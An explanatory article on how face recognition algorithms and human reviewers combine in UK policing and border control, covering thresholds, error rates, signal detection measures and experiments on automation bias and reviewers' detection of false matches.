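# How human and machine judgement combine in policing and border control: face matching, review and field evaluation

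## How a face comparison becomes a decision about a person

Face recognition software estimates how alike two faces are. Police forces use it to identify an unknown face, and border agencies use it to check that the person holding a passport is its owner. In both settings a person usually plays some part in the outcome, such as an officer at a passport desk, an operator in a police identification unit or a constable standing near a camera. Anyone who checks or uses the software's output is a reviewer, whatever their job title. The reviewer and the software can work together in different ways, called interaction patterns. An interaction pattern determines which of them judges first, what information each receives about the other's judgement, and who makes the decision.

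### A traveller and a suspect

A traveller landing in the United Kingdom with a chipped passport can use an ePassport gate. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *A re-inspection of ePassport gates* (2023) gives the official definition, a gate that compares a live photo of the user with the image on the passport's chip. The traveller scans the passport, stands on a pair of footprints marked on the floor and looks up at the camera. For most people, the exit doors then open. If they stay shut, a host directs the traveller to a Border Force officer nearby, according to the official *e-Passport Gate Guidance*. The face comparison is one possible reason, but the government page *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)*, updated in November 2026, also lists questions about the document or the traveller's nationality, and missing digital permission to travel.

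Police may have one usable frame of a suspect from a shop's camera, but no name. A 2026 briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's office for science and technology research, describes the usual process. Police compare the frame with the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records. The software ranks the most similar images but does not declare a match. An operator checks the list for a match and passes any they find to the investigating officers, who decide what to do about it.

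### Comparing, searching and scanning

The gate compares one live image with one stored image to check whether they show the same person. Technical papers call this one-to-one comparison verification. The suspect's frame is a probe image, which the software compares with every entry in a database. This one-to-many search is called identification.

Live facial recognition is a third task. Cameras compare each passer-by with a watchlist of wanted people and immediately alert nearby officers when there is a possible match. Computationally this is another one-to-many search, but it runs on everyone who walks past, and almost none of them are on the watchlist. Officers in South Wales and Gwent can also photograph someone in front of them and run a search from a phone. POST counts 4.6 million faces scanned live across England and Wales in 2024, and 252,798 retrospective searches, which use an image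 from a past event.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

All three tasks use the same operation, which Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) summarise in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*. The algorithm finds the face in each image, converts it into a long list of numbers that in effect describes its characteristics, and compares the two lists to produce a similarity score. It declares a match if the score is above a set threshold.

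The score is easy to misread. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main independent tests of these algorithms, and its *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns that similarity scores are not probabilities of a match. Each developer picks its own scale. *State of the Art in Biometrics*, a set of 2024 NIST tutorial slides by Grother, Ngan and Watson, reports different algorithms' scores for two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2021 algorithm from Idemia scored the pair at 7438.78 and a 2022 algorithm from Paravision scored it at 0.383, and both scores are strong matches. A 2014 algorithm from NEC gave 0.562, which is higher than Paravision's score but was a failed match.

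A face comparison can produce a false match, where photographs of two different people score at or above the threshold, or a false non-match, where two photographs of the same person score below it. The false match rate is the share of different-person comparisons that produce a false match. To estimate it, NIST pairs photographs of people of the same sex and ethnicity and of similar age, because a test full of obviously different faces would make the software look more accurate than it is.

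Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. Grother and colleagues illustrate this with an invented search whose top scores are 3.142, 2.998 and 1.626. If the first face is the right one, a threshold of 3.0 returns only that face. Lowering the threshold to 2.9 adds an innocent person to the results, while raising it to 3.2 excludes the right person. Reducing both errors at once requires a better algorithm or a better photograph.

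Choosing a threshold is harder for searches. When a person is absent from the database, the software has to score every entry below the threshold, so a bigger database creates more chances for error. At a false match rate of one in a million, a common setting in tests, a search of 16.5 million records for someone who is not there would return about sixteen faces above the threshold. Operators therefore need a stricter threshold for searches than for one-to-one checks. The estimate of sixteen is rough, because a database of mixed ages and sexes would yield fewer, blurred footage behaves differently from test photographs, and some search algorithms adjust their scores to hold false alarms steady. For searches, NIST counts errors per search rather than per comparison. Its false positive identification rate is the share of searches for absent people that return anyone above the threshold.

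Published error rates also depend on the choice of denominator. POST reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 live alerts in 2024–25 were true, at a threshold of 0.6, and gives a false positive rate of 0.0003%. For ten false alerts to produce that rate, the denominator must be all the faces scanned, some three to four million. That rate matters to someone walking past the van. For someone the officers are about to stop, the relevant figure is the share of alerts that were false, which is about 0.5%, or one in two hundred.

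The false alarm rate also differs between groups of people. A system normally applies one fixed threshold because it cannot adjust to whoever is in the photograph. For one algorithm in NIST's results, searches with photographs of East Asian women who were absent from the database raised false alarms about 200 times as often as searches with photographs of East European women. The test database held over three times as many East Asian women, which gave more chances of a false match, but this explains only a small part of the gap. *Benchmarking and Evaluation* (Liguori, 2026) reports similar figures from a June 2026 talk by NIST's Patrick Grother, with error rates ranging from roughly 1 in 16,000 in one group to 1 in 72 in another.

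### Sensitivity, criterion and AUC

People make the same two errors, and they too have something like a threshold. One passport officer may say "same person" only when certain, while a colleague says it readily. Counting correct answers mixes this readiness up with the ability to tell faces apart. Psychologists separate them with two quantities from signal detection theory:

sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

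criterion: c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of same-person pairs that the judge calls "same", and the false-alarm rate is the share of different-person pairs that the judge calls "same". The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of zero means the judge is doing no better than guessing, and a positive c means the judge is biased towards answering "different".

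Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, asked 801 untrained volunteers to rate pairs of good-quality portraits. The volunteers called 67% of the same-person pairs "same", and wrongly said "same" for 8.5% of the easiest group of different-person pairs. The z values are 0.44 and −1.37, which gives d′ = 0.44 + 1.37 = 1.81 and c = −½ (0.44 − 1.37), or about 0.46. An imaginary reviewer with 82% hits and 18% false alarms has z values of 0.915 and −0.915, so d′ is 1.83 and c is zero. This reviewer and the volunteers are almost equally good at telling faces apart, but at a border the volunteers would hold up nearly twice as many honest travellers and let through about half as many impostors.

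When judges answer on a scale from "certainly different" to "certainly the same", a single figure, the AUC, can summarise their accuracy across every possible cut-off. AUC is the area under the curve that plots hits against false alarms as the cut-off moves. It equals the chance that a judge rates a random same-person pair as more alike than a random different-person pair, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If the ratings for both kinds of pair follow bell curves of equal width, a d′ of 1.81 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.90. An algorithm's similarity score is also a rating on a scale, so *Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) can use AUC to compare people and an algorithm on the same images. AUC does not show how accurate a gate is at the single cut-off it uses.

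### How well people do unaided

Most people are very good at recognising faces they know, which probably leads them to overrate their ability with strangers' faces. In the research that Carragher and colleagues review, the average person errs on 10–30% of pairs of unfamiliar faces, depending on the test. In their own data, 101 participants working without help on a standard set of face pairs averaged 76% correct. Individuals vary widely, from those who are perfect or close to it on test after test to those who barely do better than chance. Performance also drops under time pressure and as a session wears on, which is a problem for airport checks.

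In these tests, half the pairs typically show different people, whereas impostors at a real border are rare. The proportion of mismatched pairs may affect people's answers. Edakoth and colleagues suspect that their volunteers leaned towards answering "different" partly because nine of the twelve pairs each volunteer saw showed different people.

Comparing faces for a living does not reliably make people better at it, but two groups of specialists score well above the general public. Forensic facial examiners learn to set aside the overall impression of a face and compare images feature by feature, and they write reports that they may have to defend in court. Grother and colleagues put the examiners' training at two to four years. Super-recognisers are people with an exceptional natural ability with faces, and researchers and some employers identify them by testing. The 2018 study *Face Recognition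 Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Super-recognizers, and Machines*, as Grother and colleagues summarise it, found no statistical difference in accuracy between the two groups, but a large spread within each. A job title is therefore weak evidence of how accurate a particular reviewer is. Many people who review matches belong to neither group. Edakoth and colleagues note that agencies often employ staff with no formal training in face comparison, or give them too little time for a feature-by-feature examination.

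### How accurate the machines are

Face-matching algorithms have improved very quickly. In the NIST tests that Grother and colleagues report, software from the US developer Rank One Computing missed 28% of same-person pairs in 2017 and under 0.2% in 2023, at a false match rate of one in a million. Performance of that order is no longer unusual. More than 350 algorithms have gone through NIST's one-to-one test, and the one ranked 112th on border photographs in March 2026 missed 1.08% of same-person pairs at the same false match rate, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

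By the formulas above, that mid-table result gives a d′ of about 7 and a criterion of about 1.2. The untrained volunteers had a d′ of 1.81. The comparison is unfair to the volunteers, because they saw pairs that commercial algorithms had scored as unusually alike, while most pairs in a NIST test are easy. Still, on ordinary good photographs, algorithms are now clearly more accurate than people.

According to Liguori's notes on Grother's 2026 talk, accuracy is near 100% only when a recent algorithm searches with a recent, unmanipulated image that has limited problems of pose and quality, and the right person is in the database. The software still fails on twins and look-alikes. In one demonstration, Grother and colleagues used a photograph of their co-author Mei Ngan's sister to search 12 million police portraits plus one of Ngan. Ten algorithms ranked Ngan first. The scores were weak, so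 a threshold could have suppressed the result, but a system that lists the nearest faces regardless of score would have given a reviewer a plausible but wrong candidate.

### Who sees what, and who can overrule

The table sets out the main interaction patterns in their plain forms. Real deployments sometimes mix them.

| Interaction pattern | What the machine does | What the person sees | Who decides, and who can overrule |
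|---|---|---|---|
| Aid first, then human decision | Compares a pair and gives a verdict | Both images and the verdict, before answering | The person decides, and can overturn either "same" or "different" |
| Human review of machine matches | Declares a match above the threshold | Only the declared matches | The person can reject a match, but cannot recover one the machine missed |
| Candidate list | Ranks a database by similarity | The probe image and the top faces, sometimes with scores | The person picks one face or none, but cannot pick anyone the list omits |
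| Independent judgements combined | Scores a pair | Both images, without the score | A fixed rule, such as an average, decides; neither side overrules the other |
| Machine decides, exceptions go to a person | Accepts a case or refers it | Only the referred cases | The machine's acceptance is final; the person decides the rest and can accept someone the machine refused |

Carragher and colleagues study the first pattern, in which the machine's output is a decision aid. In principle, this gives the person the most power, since they see every case and can correct any error. But people who have seen the machine's answer tend to shift their own towards it. Phillips and colleagues avoid this by keeping the human and machine judgements separate. People rate each pair of faces on a five-point scale, the researchers rescale the algorithm's scores to match, and the average of the two is the final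 answer.

The search for the suspect on the shop's footage produces a candidate list. In a live alert, the machine flags a match for officers to review. At the border gate, the machine decides and refers exceptions to an officer. The last two arrangements both involve a person, but they protect against opposite mistakes. Officers who review live alerts can catch a false match, but they aren't alerted to a wanted man who scored just below the threshold. The officer behind the gates can help an honest traveller whom the machine failed to recognise, but the machine lets through any impostor it accepts without referring him to the officer.

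The threshold also affects how much work reviewers get, and NIST notes that operators may set it to limit how many candidates reach human reviewers. A stricter threshold on a street camera gives officers fewer alerts to check, but at a passport gate it lengthens the queue at the desk, because more genuine travellers fail to match their own passports.

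## What happens when the reviewer sees the machine's verdict first

Psychologists use an experiment to find out how often people correct a machine's mistakes when they see its verdict before giving their own. Participants see two photographs with the word "same" or "different" beside them and decide whether the photographs show the same person. The researchers deliberately make some of the labels wrong.

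Most of these experiments test for automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output when it is wrong. They find it, but they also show that people reject many correct verdicts. When the machine is accurate, these rejections can do more damage than automation bias, because far more of its verdicts are correct than wrong.

### Right, wrong and unresolved labels

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, modelled their task on the work of an officer supervising passport gates. They ran three experiments, each with 30 students. Every student judged 210 pairs of photographs, of which 15 showed different people. Each pair carried a green "same", a red "different" or a yellow "unresolved" label. The researchers assigned these labels themselves instead of using a real system. They made 60% correct and 20% wrong, and left 20% unresolved to represent the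 travellers a gate refers to an officer.

In the first experiment the researchers told the students to ignore the labels. In the second they told them to check each pair carefully, because some labels would be wrong. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Instruction and type of pair | Correct label | Unresolved | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels, same person | 81 | 76 | 72 |
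| Ignore the labels, different people | 69 | 63 | 61 |
| Check the labels, same person | 85 | 74 | 66 |
| Check the labels, different people | 70 | 69 | 48 |

Even students who were trying to ignore the labels scored eight or nine points higher with a correct label than with a wrong one. When students checked the labels instead, which is closer to a reviewer's job, the gap roughly doubled. The most worrying result is that students in the second experiment caught only 48% of impostors (pairs showing different people) when the label read "same", compared with 69% when they saw no label. They also rejected 15% of the correct "same" labels and 30% of the correct "different" ones.

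The third experiment first built up the students' trust by giving them feedback on their answers to the first 70 pairs and showing no wrong labels until the last 70. In that final block, accuracy was 25 points lower with wrong labels than with correct ones on same-person pairs, and 39 points lower on different-person pairs. The 39-point figure is shaky because the block contained only one different-person pair with a wrong label. Still, the effect was in the same direction as in the other two experiments. A reviewer using a good system would also see a long run of correct verdicts before a wrong one.

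### Does the label move the criterion or distract the eye?

Fysh and Bindemann suggested that the students paid attention to the label at the expense of the faces. People may instead look just as carefully, but require less resemblance to answer "same" when the label reads "same", and more when it reads "different". The first mechanism would lower sensitivity, and the second would shift the criterion.

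Researchers can test whether the machine's label distracts people from the faces by looking only at pairs with identical labels. If every pair in a group is labelled "same", the label cannot help anyone pick out the impostors, so any success must come from looking at the faces. If the label is distracting, people should do worse at this than they do with no label.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, made this comparison with 376 paid volunteers in Maryland, excluding 33 who misjudged pairs of celebrities. The volunteers rated 12 difficult pairs on a seven-point scale, from certainly different to certainly the same. One group saw no verdicts. The other two saw a "same" or "different" verdict on every pair, and were told it came from a computer in one group and from a human in the other. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw "same" and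 half saw "different", so the verdicts were right only half the time.

The volunteers wrongly accepted 19% of different-person pairs without a label, 25% when the label read "same" and 17% when it read "different". The criterion was 0.05 under a "same" label and 0.27 under a "different" one, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. Sensitivity (d′) hardly changed. It was 1.24 under a "same" label, 1.38 under a "different" one and 1.39 without a label, with overlapping intervals. Howard and colleagues concluded that labels bias the decision without making people worse at telling faces apart.

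They describe the shift as a full step on the response scale, enough to turn "I am not sure" into "I am somewhat certain this is the same person". The full step is how far the criterion moved around the middle of the scale, whereas the average rating moved by 0.39 of a point.

The earlier results mostly fit this account too when the second experiment's averages are regrouped by label. Under a "same" label, the students answered "same" to 85% of same-person pairs and 52% of different-person pairs, a d′ of about 0.99. Under a "different" label, the figures were 66% and 30%, a d′ of about 0.94. For unresolved pairs, d′ was 1.14. The labels may have slightly reduced sensitivity, but the criterion shifted much more, from −0.54 under "same" to 0.06 under "different". These values are approximate because a d′ calculated from group averages can differ from the average of individual scores.

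The attention account could still matter outside these experiments. Neither study tracked eye movements, and the Maryland volunteers had only a short booklet to complete and no time limit. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) cites medical research in which people working under time pressure searched X-rays less when they had an automated aid. A reviewer late in a shift might well stop looking carefully at the photographs.

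Verdicts that the Maryland volunteers were told came from a person moved their answers just as much as verdicts they were told came from a computer. Yet before the task, 18% of the volunteers asked about other people said they did not trust them to identify someone, while 8% of those asked about computers said the same of computers. Some of what researchers call automation bias may be the influence of any earlier opinion, whether from a person or a machine. If so, a second human checker who sees the first one's answer would have the same problem.

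### Better than alone, worse than the machine

The invented labels in these two studies were wrong far more often than a modern algorithm would be, and the researchers did not base the wrong labels on which faces algorithms confuse. Neither study measured how well the same people did unaided. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, addressed all three gaps in five experiments with members of the public recruited online.

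Participants judged 84 pairs alone and then 84 more with a line on the screen giving the computer's answer. The researchers ran a real algorithm on the photographs, and it got every pair right. To create errors, in most of the experiments they reversed its verdict on the pairs that scored closest to its threshold, which a slightly worse algorithm would be most likely to get wrong. In all but one experiment they told participants exactly how accurate the verdicts would be.

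The table gives average accuracy in per cent. The last row comes from the later study by Carragher and colleagues, which used a different face test and 160 participants. The final column is the midpoint between the machine's accuracy and the people's own.

| Machine's errors and instructions | Machine alone | People alone | People with the machine | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the threshold | 97.6 | 75.5 | 83.5 | 86.5 |
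| Near the threshold, similarity score shown | 97.6 | 76.2 | 86.6 | 86.9 |
| Near the threshold | 92.9 | 76.6 | 84.0 | 84.8 |
| Near the threshold, accuracy not disclosed | 92.9 | 74.3 | 81.2 | 83.6 |
| On pairs people find easy | 90.5 | 75.3 | 82.9 | 82.9 |
| On pairs people find hard | 90.5 | 76.5 | 83.1 | 83.5 |
| Poor machine | 54.8 | 73.9 | 73.6 | 64.4 |
| Near the threshold, later study | 95.0 | 82.2 | 91.3 | 88.6 |

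In every experiment, an accurate machine improved people's accuracy, but they would have done better still by copying its answers. They accepted some of its errors and overruled many of its correct verdicts. Hua and colleagues found the same pattern with 129 participants and a machine that was 92.3% accurate, even though participants recorded their own answer before seeing the verdict. Hua and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which participants still made mistakes when shown machine verdicts that were always correct.

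The inaccurate machine did no measurable harm, even when participants knew only that it would be right on "most" trials. People do not simply obey the machine, and these participants may have been able to sense that its advice was bad.

The experiment in the fifth row of the table tested the strongest practical argument for human review, that a person will catch mistakes that look absurd to anyone. Carragher and Hancock placed the machine's errors on pairs that at least 89% of people had judged correctly without help. They predicted that the team would now beat the machine, but it did not. Participants judged those easy pairs less accurately when the wrong verdict appeared beside them, and they kept overruling correct verdicts on other pairs.

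### How far from ideal?

Comparing a person's accuracy with the machine's is a crude measure, because it doesn't show how well the person could have done with the same advice. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) sets out several statistical models of advice-taking to compare people against. Its participants judged whether images of coloured dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with an aid that was right 93% of the time.

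In the best possible strategy, the person and the machine each estimate the strength of the evidence, and the final decision weights each estimate by how sensitive its source is. If their errors are independent, the resulting sensitivity is:

ideal d′ = √(d′ of person² + d′ of machine²)

A simpler strategy is always to defer to the person or the machine, whichever is more accurate. One of the weakest strategies is the coin-flip model, in which the person decides alone, keeps the answer if the machine agrees and tosses a coin if it does not. The team then follows each of them in half of the disagreements, so its accuracy is the midpoint between theirs, as in the last column of the table.

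In the first experiment of the table, participants had a d′ of 1.67 unaided, and the machine had a d′ of 3.96. The ideal combination would have a d′ of 4.30, or about 98.4% accuracy if the judge leans neither way. Always deferring to the machine gives 97.6%, and tossing a coin gives 86.5%. With the machine's help, participants scored 83.5%. Across the experiments with an accurate machine, participants' results were mostly at or just below the coin-flip figure, although those in the later study did somewhat better.

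Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, used a full statistical analysis to compare Carragher and Hancock's data with models of this kind. They found that aided performance was highly inefficient and closest to the worst strategies they tested. The dot experiments had given much the same result, which suggests that the difficulty lies more in how people use advice than in faces themselves.

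An ordinary reviewer can add little to a very good machine. Perfect use of the advice would have raised accuracy only from 97.6% to 98.4%, assuming that the person's errors and the machine's are unrelated. Carragher and Hancock found that people tended to do worse on pairs where the real algorithm's result was less clear-cut, so the highest achievable accuracy is probably lower.

These models also imply that a criterion shift can be the right response to the machine's verdict. A person making ideal use of a "same" verdict should become readier to answer "same", and the shift should be larger the more reliable the machine is. Bartlett and McCarley report that people generally shift in the right direction but not far enough. For the Maryland volunteers, whose labels were right half the time, any shift was a mistake. For someone working with a machine that is right 97.6% of the time, the usual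 shift is too small. The shift also applies to every pair, so the person accepts more of the machine's correct verdicts and more of its errors, without getting better at telling them apart.

### Hard pairs and bad advice

A reviewer might tell good advice from bad by noticing when the machine gets an obvious pair wrong, but this is harder when few pairs are obvious. In *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching*, Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025) gave 320 people 30 pairs each, from either a normal or a hard set. Participants first answered on their own, then most saw the machine's suggestion and similarity score and could change their answer.

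On the normal set, a machine that was right 95% of the time raised accuracy from 71% to 80%, and one that was right 5% of the time lowered it from 64% to 61%. On the hard set, the first machine raised accuracy from 58% to 65%, but the second lowered it from 54% to 38%. Participants who worked on the hard set also rated the inaccurate machines about as useful as the accurate one. Nobody would install a machine that is wrong 95% of the time, but the result matters because people seem least able to notice bad advice on difficult photographs, where a reviewer would most need to.

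The researchers also tested a machine whose accuracy fell from 95% to 50% and then 5%. On the normal set, its suggestions lowered participants' accuracy from 71% to 67% when they had no warning of the changes, and from 70% to 69% when a notice announced each one. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues interpret this as automation bias caused by the machine's early success, which a simple notice can prevent. This is plausible, but each condition had only 20 people and their scores varied widely, so the three-point difference between the two drops is weak evidence. The 16-point fall on the hard set is more convincing.

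### When review raises accuracy

Suppose the machine is right in a share *a* of cases. The reviewer overturns a share *o* of its correct verdicts and corrects a share *k* of its errors. The team is right when the reviewer leaves a correct verdict alone or corrects a wrong one:

team accuracy = a(1 − o) + (1 − a)k

This is higher than the machine's own accuracy, *a*, only if (1 − a)k is greater than ao. Rearranging gives the condition for useful review:

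k/o > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the number of correct verdicts the machine gives for every error, which is 19 at 95% accuracy and 99 at 99% accuracy. At 95%, a reviewer who catches every error must still overturn fewer than one in 19 correct verdicts. At 99%, the limit is one in 99, or one in 198 if the reviewer catches only half the errors.

Participants in the later study by Carragher and colleagues fell well short of this. The machine alone was 95% accurate, and people working with it were 91.3% accurate. If they corrected every error the machine made, they must have overturned about 9% of its correct verdicts. Their ratio of *k* to *o* was then about 11, and it was lower if they corrected fewer errors. They needed a ratio of 19 to match the machine's accuracy.

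Review did help in Fysh and Bindemann's experiments because the labels, leaving out the unresolved pairs, were right only 75% of the time, so the ratio only had to exceed 3. In the second experiment, the students corrected about 65% of the wrong labels and overturned about 16% of the right ones, a ratio of 4, and their accuracy came to 79%. If they corrected and overturned labels at the same rates with a machine that was right 95% of the time, accuracy would fall to 83%. A reviewer who improved the results of an early, error-prone system can therefore make them worse after an upgrade without doing anything differently.

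A reviewer may ignore the verdict and judge each pair independently, with accuracy *p*. If the machine's errors are no harder to judge than other pairs, this reviewer corrects a share *p* of them and overturns a share 1 − *p* of the correct verdicts. The condition then becomes *p* > *a*, so an independent reviewer with the final say improves on the machine's results only by being more accurate than the machine. A less accurate reviewer can help only by overruling the machine mainly where it is likely to be wrong.

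Telling reviewers to be more sceptical may not help them distinguish the machine's correct verdicts from its wrong ones. Fysh and Bindemann's students corrected more wrong labels when told to ignore them (71%) than when told to check them (65%), but they also overturned more correct ones (20% against 16%). The two shares tend to move together, as they would if the instruction changed how readily students overruled a label but not how well they compared faces (a criterion shift).

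### When a false match costs more

Accuracy treats all errors as equal. A false match can put an innocent person under arrest, or let an impostor through a border, and an agency may reasonably consider it much worse than a missed match. Suppose it counts a false match as *R* times as costly. The machine's two verdicts then need separate conditions, with *a* now standing for the share of that particular verdict that is right:

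for "same" verdicts: k/o > (1/R) × a/(1 − a)

for "different" verdicts: k/o > R × a/(1 − a)

Overturning a wrong "same" verdict removes a serious error, while overturning a right one creates only a minor error, so the threshold for overturning falls. For "different" verdicts it rises, because wrongly overturning one creates the serious error. If *a* is 0.99 and *R* is 20, the ratio has to exceed about 5 to overturn a "same" verdict and 1,980 to overturn a "different" one. An agency with those priorities should have people check the matches but should hardly ever let them change a non-match to a match by eye.

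If 990 of 1,000 "same" verdicts are right, a reviewer who catches 60% of the false matches and rejects 10% of the true ones removes six false matches and loses 99 true ones. Accuracy falls from 99% to 89.7%. If each false match counts as 20 and each missed match as 1 (*R* = 20), total harm still falls, from 200 to 179. At *R* = 10, it rises from 100 to 139. The break-even value is 16.5. Experiments can estimate *k* and *o*, but the police force or border agency has to judge how harmful each error is, set *R* accordingly and defend that choice.

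Automation bias makes this harder, because it may be strongest on different-person pairs, where errors do the most harm. In the second and third experiments, wrong labels lowered the students' accuracy more on different-person pairs than on same-person pairs. In Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, a wrong verdict lowered accuracy by an average of 15 points on different-person pairs and 5 points on same-person pairs. However, this covered only four pairs of photographs, and the gap nearly disappears after allowing for changes in the control group. Where impostors are rare, almost every "same" verdict is right, and the required ratio rises again even if *R* is large.

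### Reasons for review other than accuracy

Defenders of human review can reply that these sums count only face comparisons. Howard and colleagues give two reasons for keeping a person involved. People can recognise when automated matching is inappropriate, and they can take over when it fails. An officer may see that a traveller is wearing a mask or holding a photograph up to the camera, or may know something that rules out the match. The experiments gave participants no information of this kind, so the results probably underestimate what a reviewer could contribute in such cases.

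A human reviewer can also answer for a decision and give reasons to a traveller or a court. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues expect ethical and legal requirements for oversight to rule out full automation of high-risk uses in the near future. An agency could accept some loss of average accuracy in return for having someone responsible. That is a poor trade-off if the reviewer approves nearly all of the machine's verdicts, because they would then be blamed for decisions they barely influenced.

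Both arguments support having a person present with the power to intervene. They give less support to letting that person overrule the verdict whenever the faces look different to them, which lowers accuracy in the experiments. Exceptions are also hard to handle because the officer often has to compare the faces without a usable verdict. On the unresolved pairs in Fysh and Bindemann's first two experiments, students missed between 31% and 37% of the impostors. In the third, after a long run of pairs that nearly all matched, they missed 60%.

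## Which faces the machine passes to the reviewer

In a working system, the software selects the pairs of photographs that a reviewer sees, whereas researchers selected them in the experiments on labels. An officer who reviews declared matches sees only pairs that scored above the threshold, and an operator who works through a candidate list sees only the highest-scoring faces in the database. The software has already filtered out strangers who are easy to tell apart, so the different-person pairs that remain tend to show lookalikes.

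This selection effect should get stronger as the technology improves. A more accurate algorithm or a stricter threshold passes fewer strangers to the reviewer, and those it still passes resemble the right person more closely. A larger database also contains closer lookalikes. A reviewer's score on an ordinary face-matching test may therefore overstate how well they would do at work.

The size of the effect depends on how closely an algorithm's scores match human impressions of likeness. If the two were unrelated, a false match would look to a reviewer like two strangers picked at random, and most reviewers would catch it. With perfect agreement, the algorithm's false matches would be the pairs that reviewers were most likely to mistake for the same person.

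### Catching false matches at different thresholds

Edakoth and colleagues measured the effect with four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy. They ran each one on 2,290 portraits of 2,087 people, which gave about nine million comparisons. For each algorithm they found the four thresholds at which it would wrongly match one in 1,000, one in 10,000, one in 100,000 and one in a million pairs of portraits showing different people. The thresholds mark out three bands of increasingly similar faces.

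The researchers took the three highest-scoring different-person pairs from each band, leaving out twins. They added the three lowest-scoring same-person pairs above the strictest threshold. Each of the 801 untrained volunteers judged the twelve pairs chosen with one algorithm. The volunteers had no time limit and did not see the algorithm's score or verdict. The researchers counted "I am not sure" as "different".

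| Band of false match rates | False matches accepted | False matches caught | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1.81 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 10% | about 90% | 1.70 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | 21% | 79% | 1.24 |

The figures for the middle band are calculated from its published sensitivity and criterion. The volunteers did almost as well there as in the lowest band, and clearly worse in the highest. Edakoth and colleagues write in their discussion that detection rates "dropped by more than half" at the strictest setting, which does not match their results. The share of false matches that volunteers caught fell only from about 91% to 79%, while the share they accepted more than doubled.

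The criterion also fell, from 0.46 in the lowest band to 0.18 in the highest. Closer resemblance between the faces is enough to explain the change in both measures. The calculation uses the same hit rate for every band, so a rise in false alarms lowers the criterion automatically. The researchers describe the volunteers as less inclined to answer "different" in the highest band, but this is misleading because the pairs came in random order with nothing to mark their band, so the volunteers had no reason to change their approach.

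The highest band was harder than a standard laboratory test. Edakoth and colleagues compare it with the revised Glasgow Face Matching Test, whose designers used an algorithm, expert review and ratings from novices to choose difficult pairs. People score a d′ of 1.64 to 1.75 on that test, compared with 1.24 in the highest band. Commercial algorithms can evidently find pairs of strangers that are harder to tell apart than those researchers chose for their difficulty.

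The choice of algorithm seemed to matter too. In the highest band, the published sensitivity and criterion values imply that volunteers accepted about 17% of the false matches from two of the algorithms, 24% from the third and 29% from the fourth. Edakoth and colleagues suggest that before buying an algorithm, agencies should consider how well people catch its errors. The idea is sensible, but each of these figures depends on three pairs of photographs, so one unusually convincing pair could move an algorithm from the best group to the worst. About 200 people judged each set, which makes the estimate precise for those three pairs but provides little evidence about the algorithm's other false matches.

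The volunteers recognised only 67% of same-person pairs, but this figure has a similar weakness. It comes from just six pairs, because the surveys shared some of them, and the researchers had deliberately picked low-scoring ones. Reviewers would probably reject far fewer than a third of ordinary true matches.

Other features of the design probably made the task easier than real review. All the portraits were sharp, evenly lit and taken from the front. Most of the pairs showed different people, which may have encouraged the answer "different". The volunteers also saw no machine verdict, whereas a real reviewer knows that the machine has declared a match, which makes people readier to agree. On the other hand, the researchers chose the hardest pairs in each band and tested untrained people. The results show more reliably that detection falls as the threshold rises than how many false matches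 a particular agency's staff would catch.

### Why a stricter threshold still leaves fewer errors

Edakoth and colleagues warn that stricter settings could increase the risks of high-security uses such as law enforcement, because people are worse at catching the errors that remain. Counting the errors helps to check this, so the table applies the volunteers' acceptance rates to a million comparisons between different people's faces.

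| False match rate | False matches | Removed by reviewers | Left after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 915 | 85 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 8 | 2 |

After review, the strictest setting leaves two errors and the most lenient leaves 85. The strictest setting would leave only ten without any review. Reviewers at the most lenient setting would have to accept no more than 1% of false matches to leave so few, and the volunteers accepted 8.5%. The calculation is approximate because some of the false matches at each setting belong to a higher band, but the gap is too large for this to change the result.

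The warning is correct in a narrower sense. When the machine falsely matches someone, the reviewer confirms the mistake about one time in five at the strictest setting and about one time in twelve at the most lenient. An agency that tightens the threshold therefore can't assume that review will stay as effective. It also shouldn't loosen the threshold on the grounds that a person will check the results.

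A stricter threshold misses more true matches. These four algorithms missed no more than 1% of same-person pairs at any of the settings. A strict threshold would cause more misses with blurred footage, where the right face may score poorly, so police forces using such footage have more reason to accept a lenient threshold and a longer list of suspects.

### Searching millions of faces

A search is harder to review than a single comparison, because the machine picks the closest faces out of the whole database. At a false match rate of one in a million, a search of 16.5 million records is expected to return about sixteen lookalikes. All of them would score above the highest band that Edakoth and colleagues tested, and the researchers expect people to do even worse on such faces.

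A database of that size would need a false match rate of about one in 1.65 billion to produce only one false match in every hundred searches. Nine million comparisons are far too few to find examples of the errors that would remain at that rate. The best experiment on how well people catch false matches therefore doesn't include the faces that would be hardest for a national database's reviewers.

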